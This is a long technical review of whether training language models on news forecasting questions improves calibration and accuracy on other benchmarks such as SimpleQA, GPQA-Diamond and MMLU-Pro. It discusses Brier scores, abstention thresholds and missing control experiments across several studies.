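Training on forecasting could teach a model to lower its confidence everywhere, which can help on tasks where it is overconfident and hurt on others. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer on a hard exam and gets 60% of them right. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it lowers its confidence to 60%, the score falls to 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0. On an easier exam, where the model gets 90% right, the same change raises the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.18 and the ECE from 0 to 0.30.

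Lowering confidence from 90% to 60% reduces calibration error whenever accuracy is below 75%, the midpoint between the two. A model that learned only to be less confident would therefore look better calibrated on any sufficiently hard benchmark. Researchers could detect this by testing it on easy questions, where its calibration would get worse, or by checking its AUROC, which would not change.

This lesson is easy to learn from forecasting questions because they are hard. Chandak and colleagues' final model gets only about 33% of its 302 test questions right, so an overconfident model can gain a good deal of reward just by lowering its confidence. One of their example questions is which country will face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, and the correct answer is India. Before training, the model's answer was South Korea, with 85% confidence. Partway through training, it gave the same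 answer with 60% confidence, and later it answered China with 30%. Its score for the question improved from −0.72 to −0.09, although all three answers were wrong.

Training sometimes raised the model's confidence. When asked who would wear the yellow jersey after stage eight of the 2025 Tour de France, the original model answered Jonas Vingegaard with 10% confidence, and the trained model correctly answered Tadej Pogačar with 60% confidence. The researchers chose these individual answers as illustrations, so they can't show whether training raised or lowered confidence more often.

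**A model could learn to make better use of what it knows about its own accuracy.** It may have some internal indication of whether it knows an answer but use it poorly when it states a confidence. Sarfati and colleagues' results from a forecasting model's activations suggest there is room for improvement. On the hard exam with 60% accuracy, if the model could tell that half of its answers had a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 30% chance, stating those numbers would give a Brier score of 0.15, against 0.24 for stating 60% throughout. The model could therefore improve from 0.33 to 0.24 on this exam just by being more cautious, but to score below 0.24 it would have to tell its better answers from its worse ones.

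The reward does favour this, because the average of p² is larger when the model can separate likely answers from unlikely ones. Damani and colleagues, who trained models to state confidence in ordinary question answering, suggest two reasons why the skill might generalise. First, a single model both finds the answer and judges it, so the judgement can draw on the same internal representations. Second, the model gets better at the task during training, so the right confidence keeps changing and it can't settle on a fixed number. The second reason is weaker for forecasting. In one run on 20,000 free-form questions, the accuracy of Chandak and colleagues' model rose only from 19.3% to 22.4%, which would barely change the right confidence.

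Forecasting may also be a poor way to practise this skill. The prompts usually include news passages, and the model could base its confidence on whether they mention a likely answer. It couldn't do that on a trivia question without passages. Chandak and colleagues vary the number of passages between zero and five during training, so the model gets some practice without them, but their aim was to help it cope with different amounts of news.

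Forecasting often involves conflicting or incomplete reports. A model that learned to **weigh such evidence better** should also improve on other tasks with mixed evidence, such as answering a question from several documents when an important one is missing. It should gain much less on questions about obscure facts, where the model either remembers the answer or doesn't. Damani and colleagues also suggest that reasoning about uncertainty in the chain of thought lets the model reconsider its confidence.

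Another example from Chandak and colleagues looks like this kind of learning. The question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records about its exchange visitor programme. The retrieved articles were mostly about Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, who had given Harvard 72 hours to supply information. The original model identified the mismatch, attributed it to probable loose wording in the question, and answered Noem with 95% confidence. Later in training, the model identified a reference to the Secretary of State in the question's background and correctly answered Marco Rubio, with 70% confidence.

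But in its explanation, the model wrote that Rubio already held that post in 2024, though he took office in January 2025. Training may have only made the model more likely to produce a name that was often the right answer in its training questions, which ran until April 2025. Bereket and Leskovec also caution that their model's calibrated predictions of gene-editing results do not necessarily come from rigorous reasoning about uncertainty in the chain of thought.

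Some of what a model learns from outcomes is specific to news, such as who holds which office, which companies are in the headlines and how often announced plans go ahead. None of this would help with chemistry. The model could also learn to look for someone else's prediction in the passages and repeat it, which works well for widely covered events and badly for everything else. The format of the questions may encourage other habits. About 45% of the answers in Chandak and colleagues' training questions are people's names and another 20% are locations, so a model can improve its score a lot by getting better at picking a name from an article.

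Gains on the 207 Guardian questions were uneven. Accuracy rose from 21.7% to 33.3% on world news and from 35.6% to 42.2% on Australian news. It doubled from 14.7% to 29.3% on questions beginning with "what" but fell slightly on "where" questions. Each of these groups has 25 questions or fewer, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. Accuracy stayed at 43.2% on general sport and fell from 34.4% to 33.3% on football, which together make up almost a third of the questions. If the model learned a general way of weighing evidence, it didn't lead to more correct answers on sport, although the articles may also give a forecaster less useful information about sport than about politics.

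## Testing a forecasting-trained model on science and factual questions

Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster-8B on news questions, then tested it on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, three benchmarks unrelated to the news. They report that it was better calibrated on all three than the model they started from, but they don't claim that it answered more questions correctly. Learning only to state lower confidence could have produced the same result.

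### The training questions

OpenForecaster-8B was trained from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers. The training questions came from articles that five news outlets published between June 2023 and April 2025. Forbes supplied 44% of the articles, the Hindustan Times 32%, and the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN the rest. A language model wrote candidate questions from these articles, and checks removed most of them.

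| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| First draft, up to three per article | 744,963 |
| The article clearly settles the answer | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| No leaked answer in the text | 150,500 |
| No numeric answers | 62,279 |
| Resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The rule against numeric answers removed more than half of the remaining questions, and the answers left are mostly names and places. The model therefore had very little practice at judging how much to trust a number it had calculated, and many answers in physics and chemistry are numbers.

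In an early comparison, training on 10,000 fully filtered questions produced a better forecaster than training on 30,000 from which Chandak and colleagues had removed only the leaked answers. To check the final questions' quality, they gave them to Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, along with the source articles. It answered 95% of them correctly, so few of the recorded answers can be wrong.

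They added about 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, all resolved in 2024. A random shuffle would have put fewer than ten of these in each training batch of 256, so they put the yes/no questions in separate batches, which they found was crucial for good results on those questions. The reward for a yes/no question was the negative Brier score. On both kinds of question, the model also lost a point if the grading program couldn't read an answer or a probability in its response.

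The training questions cost about $2,200 to make. The final training run went through them five times and took about 1,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. All the experiments together took about 20,000 hours.

The training made the model a better forecaster. To build the test set, Chandak and colleagues started with 1,000 questions written by a stronger model and kept only those that a model with web search could answer and that concerned events in May 2025 or later. They then reviewed these by hand and removed questions that had more than one defensible answer, were of purely local interest, or asked about things people already knew when the article appeared. On the remaining 302 questions, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with fifteen times as many parameters. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, the largest model in its own family,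 and slightly less accurate than some other large models.

### SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 short questions about obscure facts, each with one undisputed answer. Its creators looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Without a search tool, a model can answer only from what it learned in training, and a model as small as Qwen3-8B hasn't learned most of these facts. If it is well calibrated, it should therefore give most of its answers a low probability.

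GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them to be hard for people outside the field, even with web access. On these questions, a model can know all the relevant facts and still make a mistake partway through a calculation.

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the benchmark MMLU. It has about 12,000 exam questions in 14 subjects, including law and engineering, with up to ten answer options per question instead of MMLU's four.

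None of these questions came with news passages. If training prompts were equally likely to have any number of passages from zero to five, about one in six had none.

On a multiple-choice question, a well-calibrated model should almost never state a confidence below its chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. That minimum is close to zero on SimpleQA, and it disappears on multiple-choice questions if the model has to write its own answer without seeing the options. Some of the same researchers had earlier used this format for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, with a second language model comparing the answers.

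### What the training changed

Chandak and colleagues present the calibration result in a chart and a short paragraph. In the text, they don't state how much calibration improved on each benchmark or which metric the chart uses. The missing metric matters because they measure calibration in two ways. They introduce the free-form Brier score as their measure of calibration, but for their own forecasting questions they also plot calibration curves, which show how often the model is right at each level of stated confidence.

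The free-form Brier score has three parts:

free-form Brier score = accuracy² + separation − calibration error

Calibration error here is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. Separation is the variance in accuracy between the levels. The model called Graded, from the first example in this report, gets half its answers right, so the first part is 0.25. It is right 80% of the time when it states 80% and 20% of the time when it states 20%, so its calibration error is zero. Both accuracies are 0.3 away from its overall accuracy, so the separation is 0.3² = 0.09. Separation is subtracted, so the total is 0.25 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.16.

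An improvement in the free-form Brier score could therefore come from better answers, better separation of right answers from wrong ones, or smaller calibration error. ECE measures calibration error more directly, but it can also improve without any change in the model's stated confidence. If an overconfident model keeps stating 90% confidence while its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

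That makes the accuracy results important. Chandak and colleagues report them in a separate chart, as relative changes from the starting model. Relative changes can make small gains look large on a hard benchmark. For example, a model that goes from 5% to 6% on SimpleQA has improved by 20% in relative terms, but it answers only one more question in a hundred correctly.

The paper's abstract and conclusion claim only that the calibration gains carry over. *Curating the Future*, the version of the paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the same limited claim, and its summary for general readers describes calibration improvements "generalizing to unrelated benchmarks". For forecasting questions, the paper also stresses that the answers became more accurate. It would probably have done the same for science questions if the accuracy gains there had been large.

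The three benchmarks can't show much about whether the model became better at weighing conflicting evidence, because their questions come without documents. Testing that would require questions that come with several sources, some of them wrong or incomplete.

### Whether lower confidence would explain the gain

Qwen3-8B was overconfident on forecasting questions before training. The table shows by how much for one of the smaller training runs, on 20,000 free-form questions. The last row is the model's accuracy squared, which is the score it would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

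| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| Free-form Brier score (higher is better) | −0.009 | 0.086 |
| Score for the same answers at one fixed confidence | 0.037 | 0.050 |

Before training, the model would have scored 0.046 higher if it had given 19.3% confidence to every answer instead of using its own estimates. That is nearly half of the total improvement of 0.095. After training, the model scored 0.036 higher than it would have with the fixed number. It could only do this by giving higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be right, so it had not just learned to give one cautious number on forecasting questions.

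Qwen3-8B may have been able to tell its good answers from its bad ones before training, and its overconfidence in all of them may have hidden the benefit. Comparing the AUROC before and after training would show whether training improved this ability.

A general drop in confidence could account for the whole improvement on the three benchmarks. All three are meant to be difficult, and the earlier comparison of a hard and an easy exam showed that an overcautious model is hard to detect on difficult questions.

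The amount of calibration error that remains after training is more informative than the fact that it fell. If a model gets 10% of its answers right on one benchmark and 70% on another, it can't be well calibrated on both by stating the same cautious confidence everywhere.

Another of Chandak and colleagues' experiments suggests that calibration and separation can also move in opposite directions. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 10,000 forecasts, with their reasoning, from xAI's Grok-3-mini, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as OpenForecaster-8B. Adding the imitation stage led to higher accuracy and much better calibration on the forecasting test, with a nearly perfect calibration curve, but a slightly worse Brier score. If accuracy rose and calibration error fell, the formula above leaves only separation to explain the lower score. Someone looking only at the calibration curve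 would prefer this model, although its confidence was apparently a poorer guide to which forecasts to trust.

### From fewer hallucinations to a rule for abstaining

In the abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Chandak and colleagues claimed that the training itself reduces hallucinations on SimpleQA, but they gave no figure there. In the full paper, they claim only that developers could use the better calibration to reduce hallucinations, for example with the rule that substitutes "I do not know" for answers with confidence below 0.1. The abstract of *Curating the Future* doesn't mention hallucination.

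SimpleQA sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a model can give fewer incorrect answers by knowing more facts or by declining more often. If OpenForecaster-8B knows no more facts after forecasting training and attempts nearly every SimpleQA question, as it does in forecasting, it will give about as many wrong answers as before. A developer would then have to add a rule for when the model should abstain.

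One could argue that better calibration reduces hallucination by itself, because a model that gives a wrong answer 5% confidence isn't presenting it as fact. This is reasonable if people see and understand the number, but many products would show only the answer.

The paper's examples of failed forecasts show why the stated probability matters. One question asked for the official name of actress Donna D'Errico's upcoming AI voice service. The news passages didn't mention her. OpenForecaster-8B noted this in its reasoning, looked at how other celebrities had named similar products, and answered "Donna Voice" with a probability of 0.1. The real name was "Call Donna D." Another question asked when New York's election board would certify the result of the June 2025 mayoral primary. The model reasoned that certification usually takes two to six weeks, which would mean early August at the latest,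 but answered 15 August with a probability of 0.2. The correct date was 15 July.

Chandak and colleagues list such cases as a systematic failure, in which the model guesses when the passages don't contain the answer. The model still invents answers, though it now gives them low probabilities. Their suggested rule would not have removed either answer, since it only removes answers with a probability below 0.1 and "Donna Voice" has a probability of exactly 0.1.

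### What a threshold gains and costs

In a made-up example of how the rule works, three models give the same answers to 1,000 obscure questions and get 205 right. They differ only in their stated confidence.

| Answers | Right | Wrong | Overconfident | Flat | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 475 | 60% | 20.5% | 5% |
| 300 | 60 | 240 | 80% | 20.5% | 20% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 95% | 20.5% | 60% |

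Flat and Sorted are both perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, while Overconfident has an ECE of 0.525. Sorted and Overconfident both have an AUROC of 0.81 because they rank the answers in the same order. Flat has an AUROC of 0.5.

If the developer tells each model to abstain when its confidence is below 10%, Overconfident and Flat still answer all 1,000 questions. Sorted declines 500, which avoids 475 wrong answers and loses only 25 right ones. But 320 of the 500 answers it still gives are wrong.

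By the same arithmetic as Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets, a 10% threshold suits users who think a right answer does nine times as much good as a wrong answer does harm, and a 50% threshold suits users who think the good and the harm are equal. The table shows Sorted's total under both views, with one point for each right answer.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | Total if a mistake costs 1/9 of a point | Total if a mistake costs 1 point |
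|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 205 | 795 | 117 | −590 |
| Abstain below 10% | 180 | 320 | 144 | −140 |
| Abstain below 50% | 120 | 80 | 111 | 40 |

With the stricter threshold, Sorted makes a tenth as many mistakes as it would by answering every question, but it also loses 85 of its 205 right answers. That might be too cautious for trivia, while a doctor checking a dose would probably want a threshold much higher than 50%.

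Flat, like Constant in the first example of this report, does not benefit from any confidence threshold. If forecasting training turned an overconfident model into something like Flat, the model's calibration on SimpleQA would improve a great deal, but abstaining selectively could not reduce its hallucinations.

Overconfident, on the other hand, could do exactly as well as Sorted. If a developer set it to abstain below 70%, it would give the same 500 answers as Sorted does with a threshold of 10%. To find the 70% threshold, though, the developer would need similar questions with known answers, and the threshold might be wrong for the next task. Calibration that held across tasks would remove this step, because 10% would mean the same thing on a history question as on a chemistry question. Transfer would therefore be useful even if the model were no better at ranking its answers.

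A threshold of 0.1 also makes the rule nearly useless on multiple-choice questions. A calibrated model should always give at least one of four visible options a probability of 25% or more, and at least one of ten a probability of 10% or more. The threshold would have to be higher for a well-calibrated model to decline any question on GPQA-Diamond or MMLU-Pro with the options visible.

### The missing comparisons

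The benchmark results compare OpenForecaster-8B with the model it started from, so they can't show that forecasting caused the improvement. The improvement could also have come from the reward, almost any further reinforcement learning, or practice at writing a probability after every answer.

A useful control would be a model trained with the same reward on ordinary questions with known answers, such as trivia or exam questions. If it did as well on the three benchmarks, forecasting would be no better than ordinary questions as training for calibration, although its supply of fresh questions would still be an advantage. Damani and colleagues used the Brier reward on ordinary questions, but in separate experiments, so their results can't serve as this control. The comparison should also include tasks that are new to both models, since a model trained on trivia has an obvious advantage on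 SimpleQA.

A simpler control requires no model training. Researchers could fit a formula that converts Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on forecasting questions into its actual success rate, then apply the same formula to its confidence on SimpleQA. If this made Qwen3-8B as well calibrated as OpenForecaster-8B, then training had taught the model a correction that anyone could apply with a few lines of code. If OpenForecaster-8B were still better calibrated, it must have learned something about its own answers that Qwen3-8B's stated confidence didn't reflect.

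Chandak and colleagues trained versions of the model with three different rewards, but the comparison they describe uses forecasting questions. Using SimpleQA to test the version rewarded only for right answers would show how much of the gain depends on a proper scoring rule.

The number of models is another limit. Chandak and colleagues' training improved forecasts from three models outside the Qwen family (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B), but their text describes these gains only for forecasting. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose by 25 percentage points, and it overtook Qwen3-235B. It had not previously been through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so its patterns of confidence may have differed from Qwen3's. If a benchmark result held for all four models, it would be much harder to explain as a quirk of Qwen3-8B.

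GPQA-Diamond is also small for measuring calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its 198 answers evenly over ten confidence bins, each bin would hold about 20 answers, and chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07. Chance adds less to the ECE of a model that gives nearly every answer the same confidence, because its answers fall into fewer, larger bins. A small difference in ECE on GPQA-Diamond is therefore weak evidence that one model is better calibrated, particularly if one uses a wider range of confidence than the other. MMLU-Pro is about sixty times as large, so chance matters much less there. For their main results, Chandak and colleagues sampled three responses to each question, which reduces random variation in the responses but doesn't add any questions. They describe a single final training run, so it is also unclear how much the benchmark results would vary between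 runs.

Other researchers could fill most of these gaps. *OpenForecaster* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is a public release of the code for writing the questions, collecting prediction market data and running the reinforcement learning. The dataset, the trained model and Qwen3-8B are also public. Comparing the two models' AUROC on SimpleQA would take only a small fraction of the computing used for training, while a full control run on ordinary questions would take roughly another 1,000 hours on H100 chips.

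Newer forecasting systems may be harder to test in this way. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) describes EvoForesight, a system that writes forecasting tasks from each day's news, gathers evidence with external tools, and learns from the results once the events resolve. It learns through reinforcement learning that rewards good forecasts, by extracting reusable skills from its past attempts, and by creating harder tasks based on its weaknesses. Every question in its evaluation concerns a future event, so the scores measure forecasting.

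If such a system were also better calibrated on SimpleQA, the improvement could come from the model's weights, the saved skills, or the search tools, which can look up obscure facts. OpenForecaster-8B answered the questions in the three benchmarks without retrieved text, so any improvement there must come from the model itself.

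## Transfer from one kind of forecasting question to another

A yes-or-no question like "Will the government fall by June?" and an open-ended one like "Who will be the next prime minister?" have far more in common with each other than either has with a chemistry exam. If training on one format doesn't help with the other, it is harder to believe that forecasting training teaches a general skill of judging uncertainty, and any gains on chemistry need a narrower explanation.

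### Yes/no and free-form questions

Chandak and colleagues tested this by training three copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions each. One copy got yes/no questions from the prediction market Manifold, another got free-form questions written from Forbes articles, and the third got 10,000 of each. They then evaluated all three on the 207 free-form questions from The Guardian and on yes/no questions from Metaculus that resolved between May and July 2025.

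| Training questions | Free-form Brier score (higher is better) | Metaculus yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Starting point |
| 20,000 yes/no | 0.004 | Better |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Better |
| 20,000 free-form | 0.086 | No improvement |

Training on either yes/no or free-form questions did little to improve performance on the other format. Yes/no training raised the free-form score by only 0.013, less than the 0.046 the untrained model could have gained by giving every answer 19.3% confidence. So after 20,000 yes/no forecasts, the model still hadn't learned how confident to be in its free-form answers.

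The mixed training achieved more than three quarters of the free-form gain with half the free-form questions. This doesn't show that the yes/no questions helped, because extra training data usually brings smaller and smaller gains, and the 10,000 free-form questions might have done as well on their own.

The experiment changed the source of the questions as well as their format. In both training and testing, the yes/no questions came from prediction markets and the free-form ones from news articles. A cleaner experiment would write both kinds of question from the same Forbes articles. The yes/no training questions, which came from Manifold, go back five years because many markets resolve slowly. Qwen3-8B came out in April 2025, so it had probably read about many of the outcomes and could earn some of its reward by remembering them. That would make these questions poor forecasting practice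 whatever their format.

Even so, the result helps interpret the gains on SimpleQA. A SimpleQA answer has the same form as a free-form forecast, a short guess with the probability that it is right, but the subject is trivia instead of news. Yes/no forecasts keep the subject and change the format. If the model mainly learned to judge its own short answers, it could improve on trivia without improving on yes/no forecasts.

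Chandak and colleagues used both formats in the final training run, but yes/no questions made up less than 4% of the total. They tested the resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, leaving out little-traded questions and those about stock prices or other Metaculus predictions. It beat much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick, though GPT-OSS-120B did much better than all of them. If so few yes/no questions were enough to make the difference, the model may have lacked only simple knowledge, such as how often these questions resolve yes. But the yes/no training questions also came from Metaculus, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that site.

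### Multiple choice, numbers and distant dates

Chandak and colleagues also tested OpenForecaster-8B on 86 questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark made by other researchers. The questions were all yes/no or multiple choice, about events in July and August 2025. The model had the highest accuracy by a wide margin and close to the best Brier score. It had never trained on multiple-choice questions, so this is some evidence of transfer between formats. But with only 86 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy of 50% is more than ten percentage points either way.

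They also gave the model yes/no questions about events up to 2028, without news passages. Nobody can score most of these yet, so they checked whether the forecasts contradicted each other. One measure estimates how much money a trader could make by betting against the contradictions. Across ten kinds of check, this measure improved by 15% on average, and a second, statistical measure by 4%. The paper's main text gives much larger improvements, 44% and 19%, but the detailed results in its appendix don't support them.

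Consistency improved most for combined events. For example, the model's probability for "A and B" more often fit its forecasts for A and for B. However, its forecasts for an event and for the event *not* happening became less consistent, with violations up 46% on the trading measure. This is odd if training improved the model's general grasp of probability, since the rule that these two forecasts should sum to 1 is the simplest of the ten.

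Evidence on numerical forecasts is weaker. *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting*, a LessWrong post, describes its author's bot, which used OpenAI's o4-mini trained on 344 forecasting questions. A little over half of these were yes/no questions and about a fifth were numerical. The bot competed in a small Metaculus tournament against a simpler bot that used o4-mini without that training. On 9 numerical questions, the trained bot averaged 14.59 points and the simpler bot 9.25. On 26 yes/no questions, where always answering 50% would score zero, the trained bot averaged −0.70 and the simpler bot 2.40.

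The bot therefore did worse on the format it had practised most. It did best on financial questions and worst on political and legal ones, although it had trained on more politics than finance. But the trained bot also had a more elaborate research system, so the training may not explain any of these results, and with only 35 questions, luck matters a great deal.

One question the bot got wrong was whether the average Metaculus forecast that a US tax credit would start requiring domestic materials would rise above 5.7%. The bot found several law firms' analyses confirming that such a requirement had become law, and gave a probability of 74%, but the forecast did not rise. Trusting authoritative sources works when they settle the question, but this question depended on whether other forecasters would notice the new law.

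### New sources in the same format

Gains carry over much better when the format stays the same. In *Future-as-Label*, researchers at Lightning Rod trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes/no questions that an automated system wrote from news articles, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They tested the model on 500 more generated questions and 293 human-written Metaculus questions, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards.

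| Test | Measure | Before training | After training | Qwen3-235B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 generated questions | Log score (higher is better) | −0.717 | −0.598 | −0.714 |
| | Brier score (lower is better) | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 |
| | ECE (lower is better) | 0.173 | 0.060 | 0.170 |
| 293 Metaculus questions | Log score | −0.721 | −0.574 | −0.683 |
| | Brier score | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 |
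| | ECE | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.191 |

The Brier score improved more on the Metaculus questions than on the generated ones, and the ECE fell by 0.113 on both. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model brought little or no improvement, so the gain from training didn't come from smoothing out random variation. The trained model was still less well calibrated on Metaculus than on generated questions, but some of that gap may be due to chance, which adds more to the ECE of a smaller test.

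Before training, however, Qwen3-32B had a worse log score on both tests than the −0.693 it would have gotten by always answering 50%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning something simple, such as that most of the things people ask about don't happen. In one Metaculus tournament from early 2025, only 18.8% of the comparable questions resolved yes. Always answering 18.8% on a set like that would give a Brier score of 0.153, better than the trained model's 0.179. *Future-as-Label* compares the trained model only with other models, not with a constant forecast, so it is hard to tell how much of the transferred gain is skill.

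Mantic makes this comparison in a guest post hosted by Thinking Machines. It trained GPT-OSS-120B on its roughly 10,000 questions and tested it on yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament held in the second quarter of 2025. On the tournament's scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 38.6 before training, already well above that constant forecast, and 45.8 after.

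For that result, Mantic gave the model research summaries and a tool. The model describes several scenarios for when the event might happen and weights each one, and the tool calculates the probability that it happens before the deadline. Without the research and the tool, training added only 3 points, and the model never reached the score that the fully equipped model had before training.

Mantic's training and test questions have nearly the same form, "Will [event] occur before [date]?", so the test measures transfer to new events and new question writers, not to a new kind of question. Mantic lists numerical and multiple-choice questions as further work. The research summaries that the model reads in training may also mention events that the test questions ask about, because the training questions run until December 2025, months after the tournament ended. *Future-as-Label* avoids this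 problem by making all its test forecasts later than its training forecasts.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded Qwen3-235B as it researched and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events, then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to imitate the recordings. They tested the smaller model on 230 later Polymarket events, from March to May 2026. Its Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749, and it improved on both yes/no and multiple-choice events.

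This Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2, and a 50% forecast on a yes/no question scores 0.5. The trained model scored 0.539 on yes/no events, still worse than always answering 50%. The training included both formats, so the experiment can't show transfer from one to the other. All the test events came from Polymarket. The smaller model learned by copying a larger one and was not rewarded for correct forecasts, so its gains may come more from better research habits than from better judgement.

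### From reading passages to searching for them

Forecasting systems also differ in how they get their evidence. OpenForecaster-8B reads passages that a separate system has chosen, while a forecasting agent has to run its own searches and decide when to stop.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on the outcomes of the same 1,028 Polymarket events. The agent, GLM-4.5-Air, searched a news archive limited to articles published by the forecast date. It forecast each event on several dates before the event resolved, and each forecast received its own Brier reward. The researchers also trained the same model with Chandak and colleagues' method, and tested all the models on the Forecast-Dojo events and 343 FutureX questions. The scores below are on the 0 to 2 scale, where lower is better.

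| | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained with OpenForecaster's method | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

AlphaBet's gain was 0.084 on FutureX, against 0.105 on questions from the market it trained on, so most of the gain carried over to a new source of questions. OpenForecaster's method helped on FutureX but not on Forecast-Dojo, where the model scored about the same as giving every option an equal chance. The apparent decline on Forecast-Dojo could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap. Ye and colleagues attribute the weak result to training with fixed passages, which gave the model no practice at searching. In the test, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, against 12.4 for the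 untrained model.

A model can search less after training and still be better calibrated. In *Do Your Own Research*, an agent that could search during training went from 3.8 search attempts per forecast to 2.25, while its calibration improved by 30–40%. But that agent's reward depended on what it found, so it could learn which searches were worth making.

To separate skill at finding evidence from skill at turning it into probabilities, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave them to several models that couldn't search. Every model forecast better with the trained model's articles than with the untrained model's, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model did better by about 0.06, so most of the improvement came from turning evidence into probabilities. Of the two skills, this is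 the one that could help on a science exam, where there is nothing to search.

The same experiment also tested forecasts made from the question alone, without any evidence. The untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 from giving every option an equal chance. The trained model scored 0.765, about level with that baseline. Training could have just taught the model to hedge when it lacks information, which would still be useful on trivia questions it can't answer.

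Training on several dates per event helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on a single date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 when settlement was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 when it was less than three days away. Some of the improvement may come from the multi-date version having nearly four times as many training tasks, although both versions had the same number of updates at each step.

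A developer who trained DeepSeek V3.1 with simulated web tools reports that search skills also carry over to longer searches. Training with as few as three tool calls per forecast worked well when the model was allowed ten in testing. Compute rises with the square of the transcript's length, so training with three calls should take roughly a tenth as much as training with ten. One version of the model also entered live Metaculus competitions in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars, which suggests that the skill carried over from simulated tools to real ones. This is one person's account, and the main test was a backtest on 100 Metaculus questions. The training questions and tools changed along the way, so the results don't isolate the effect of any one choice.

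### Why gains don't always carry over

Luck plays a much bigger part in yes/no questions than in free-form ones. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and are always right, and the rest are guesses. On yes/no questions, half the guesses are right too, so 60% of attempts earn a good reward, but only a third of those use sound reasoning. On free-form questions where a guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, 24% of attempts are right, and more than four fifths of those use sound reasoning. Chandak and colleagues prefer free-form questions partly for this reason.

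The probabilities also mean different things. On a free-form question, a low probability means that the model has little confidence in its answer. On a yes/no question, 5% is a very confident "no", and 50% expresses complete uncertainty. If a model learned from free-form questions to give lower probabilities and did the same on yes/no questions, it would predict "no" more often without having learned anything general about uncertainty. This might improve its scores on a site where most questions resolve no, but the improvement would disappear on questions with a different mix of outcomes.

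Other sites are also skewed towards particular topics, as Kalshi is towards sports. Chandak and colleagues note that Polymarket has many questions about cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus about technology and Manifold about its users' personal lives, and that all of them have too many about US politics.

The developer who trained DeepSeek V3.1 began with prices from busy prediction markets, as Levy did in his thesis. The model's forecasts on questions from these markets improved quickly, but the gains carried over poorly to other questions. The developer guesses that the model learned to copy forecasts it found online, since busy markets attract a lot of commentary. The developer gives no figures for this comparison.

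Levy's results can't settle the matter because he judged his model by how close it came to the market's prices. A model that had learned to find and repeat published odds would do well on that test.

Tests built on Polymarket are also unlikely to show whether a model relies on other people's forecasts. For Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues kept only events with active trading on most days and enough news coverage to support an informed forecast. This makes the questions fair, but it removes the obscure ones on which such a model would fail.

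More varied training may help. The developer's last two versions trained on a wide range of questions, including personal ones such as whether someone would regret a decision, and seemed to generalise best to the 100 test questions. Chandak and colleagues found that a mixture of formats gave the best compromise across their two tests. The developer also suggests training on when an event will happen, even if the test asks only whether it happens by a certain date. A date is much harder to guess by luck than a yes/no answer, and a model that can give a probability for every date can answer the yes/no question too.

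## Whether the training changes reasoning or only stated confidence

A model can become a better forecaster by reasoning better or by assigning better probabilities to the answers it would have given anyway. Better reasoning could also help it solve a physics problem, whereas better probabilities only help people who use them, for example to decide when the model should abstain. Forecasting scores can't show which of these happened, so researchers have also looked for contradictions between a model's forecasts, read the reasoning it writes, and examined its internal activations.

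### Contradictions between forecasts

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test whether a model's probabilities are logically consistent by asking it related questions one at a time and comparing the answers. This works even for events years away, because nobody has to know the outcome. The simplest of their ten checks, negation, requires the probabilities that an event will and won't happen to add up to 100%.

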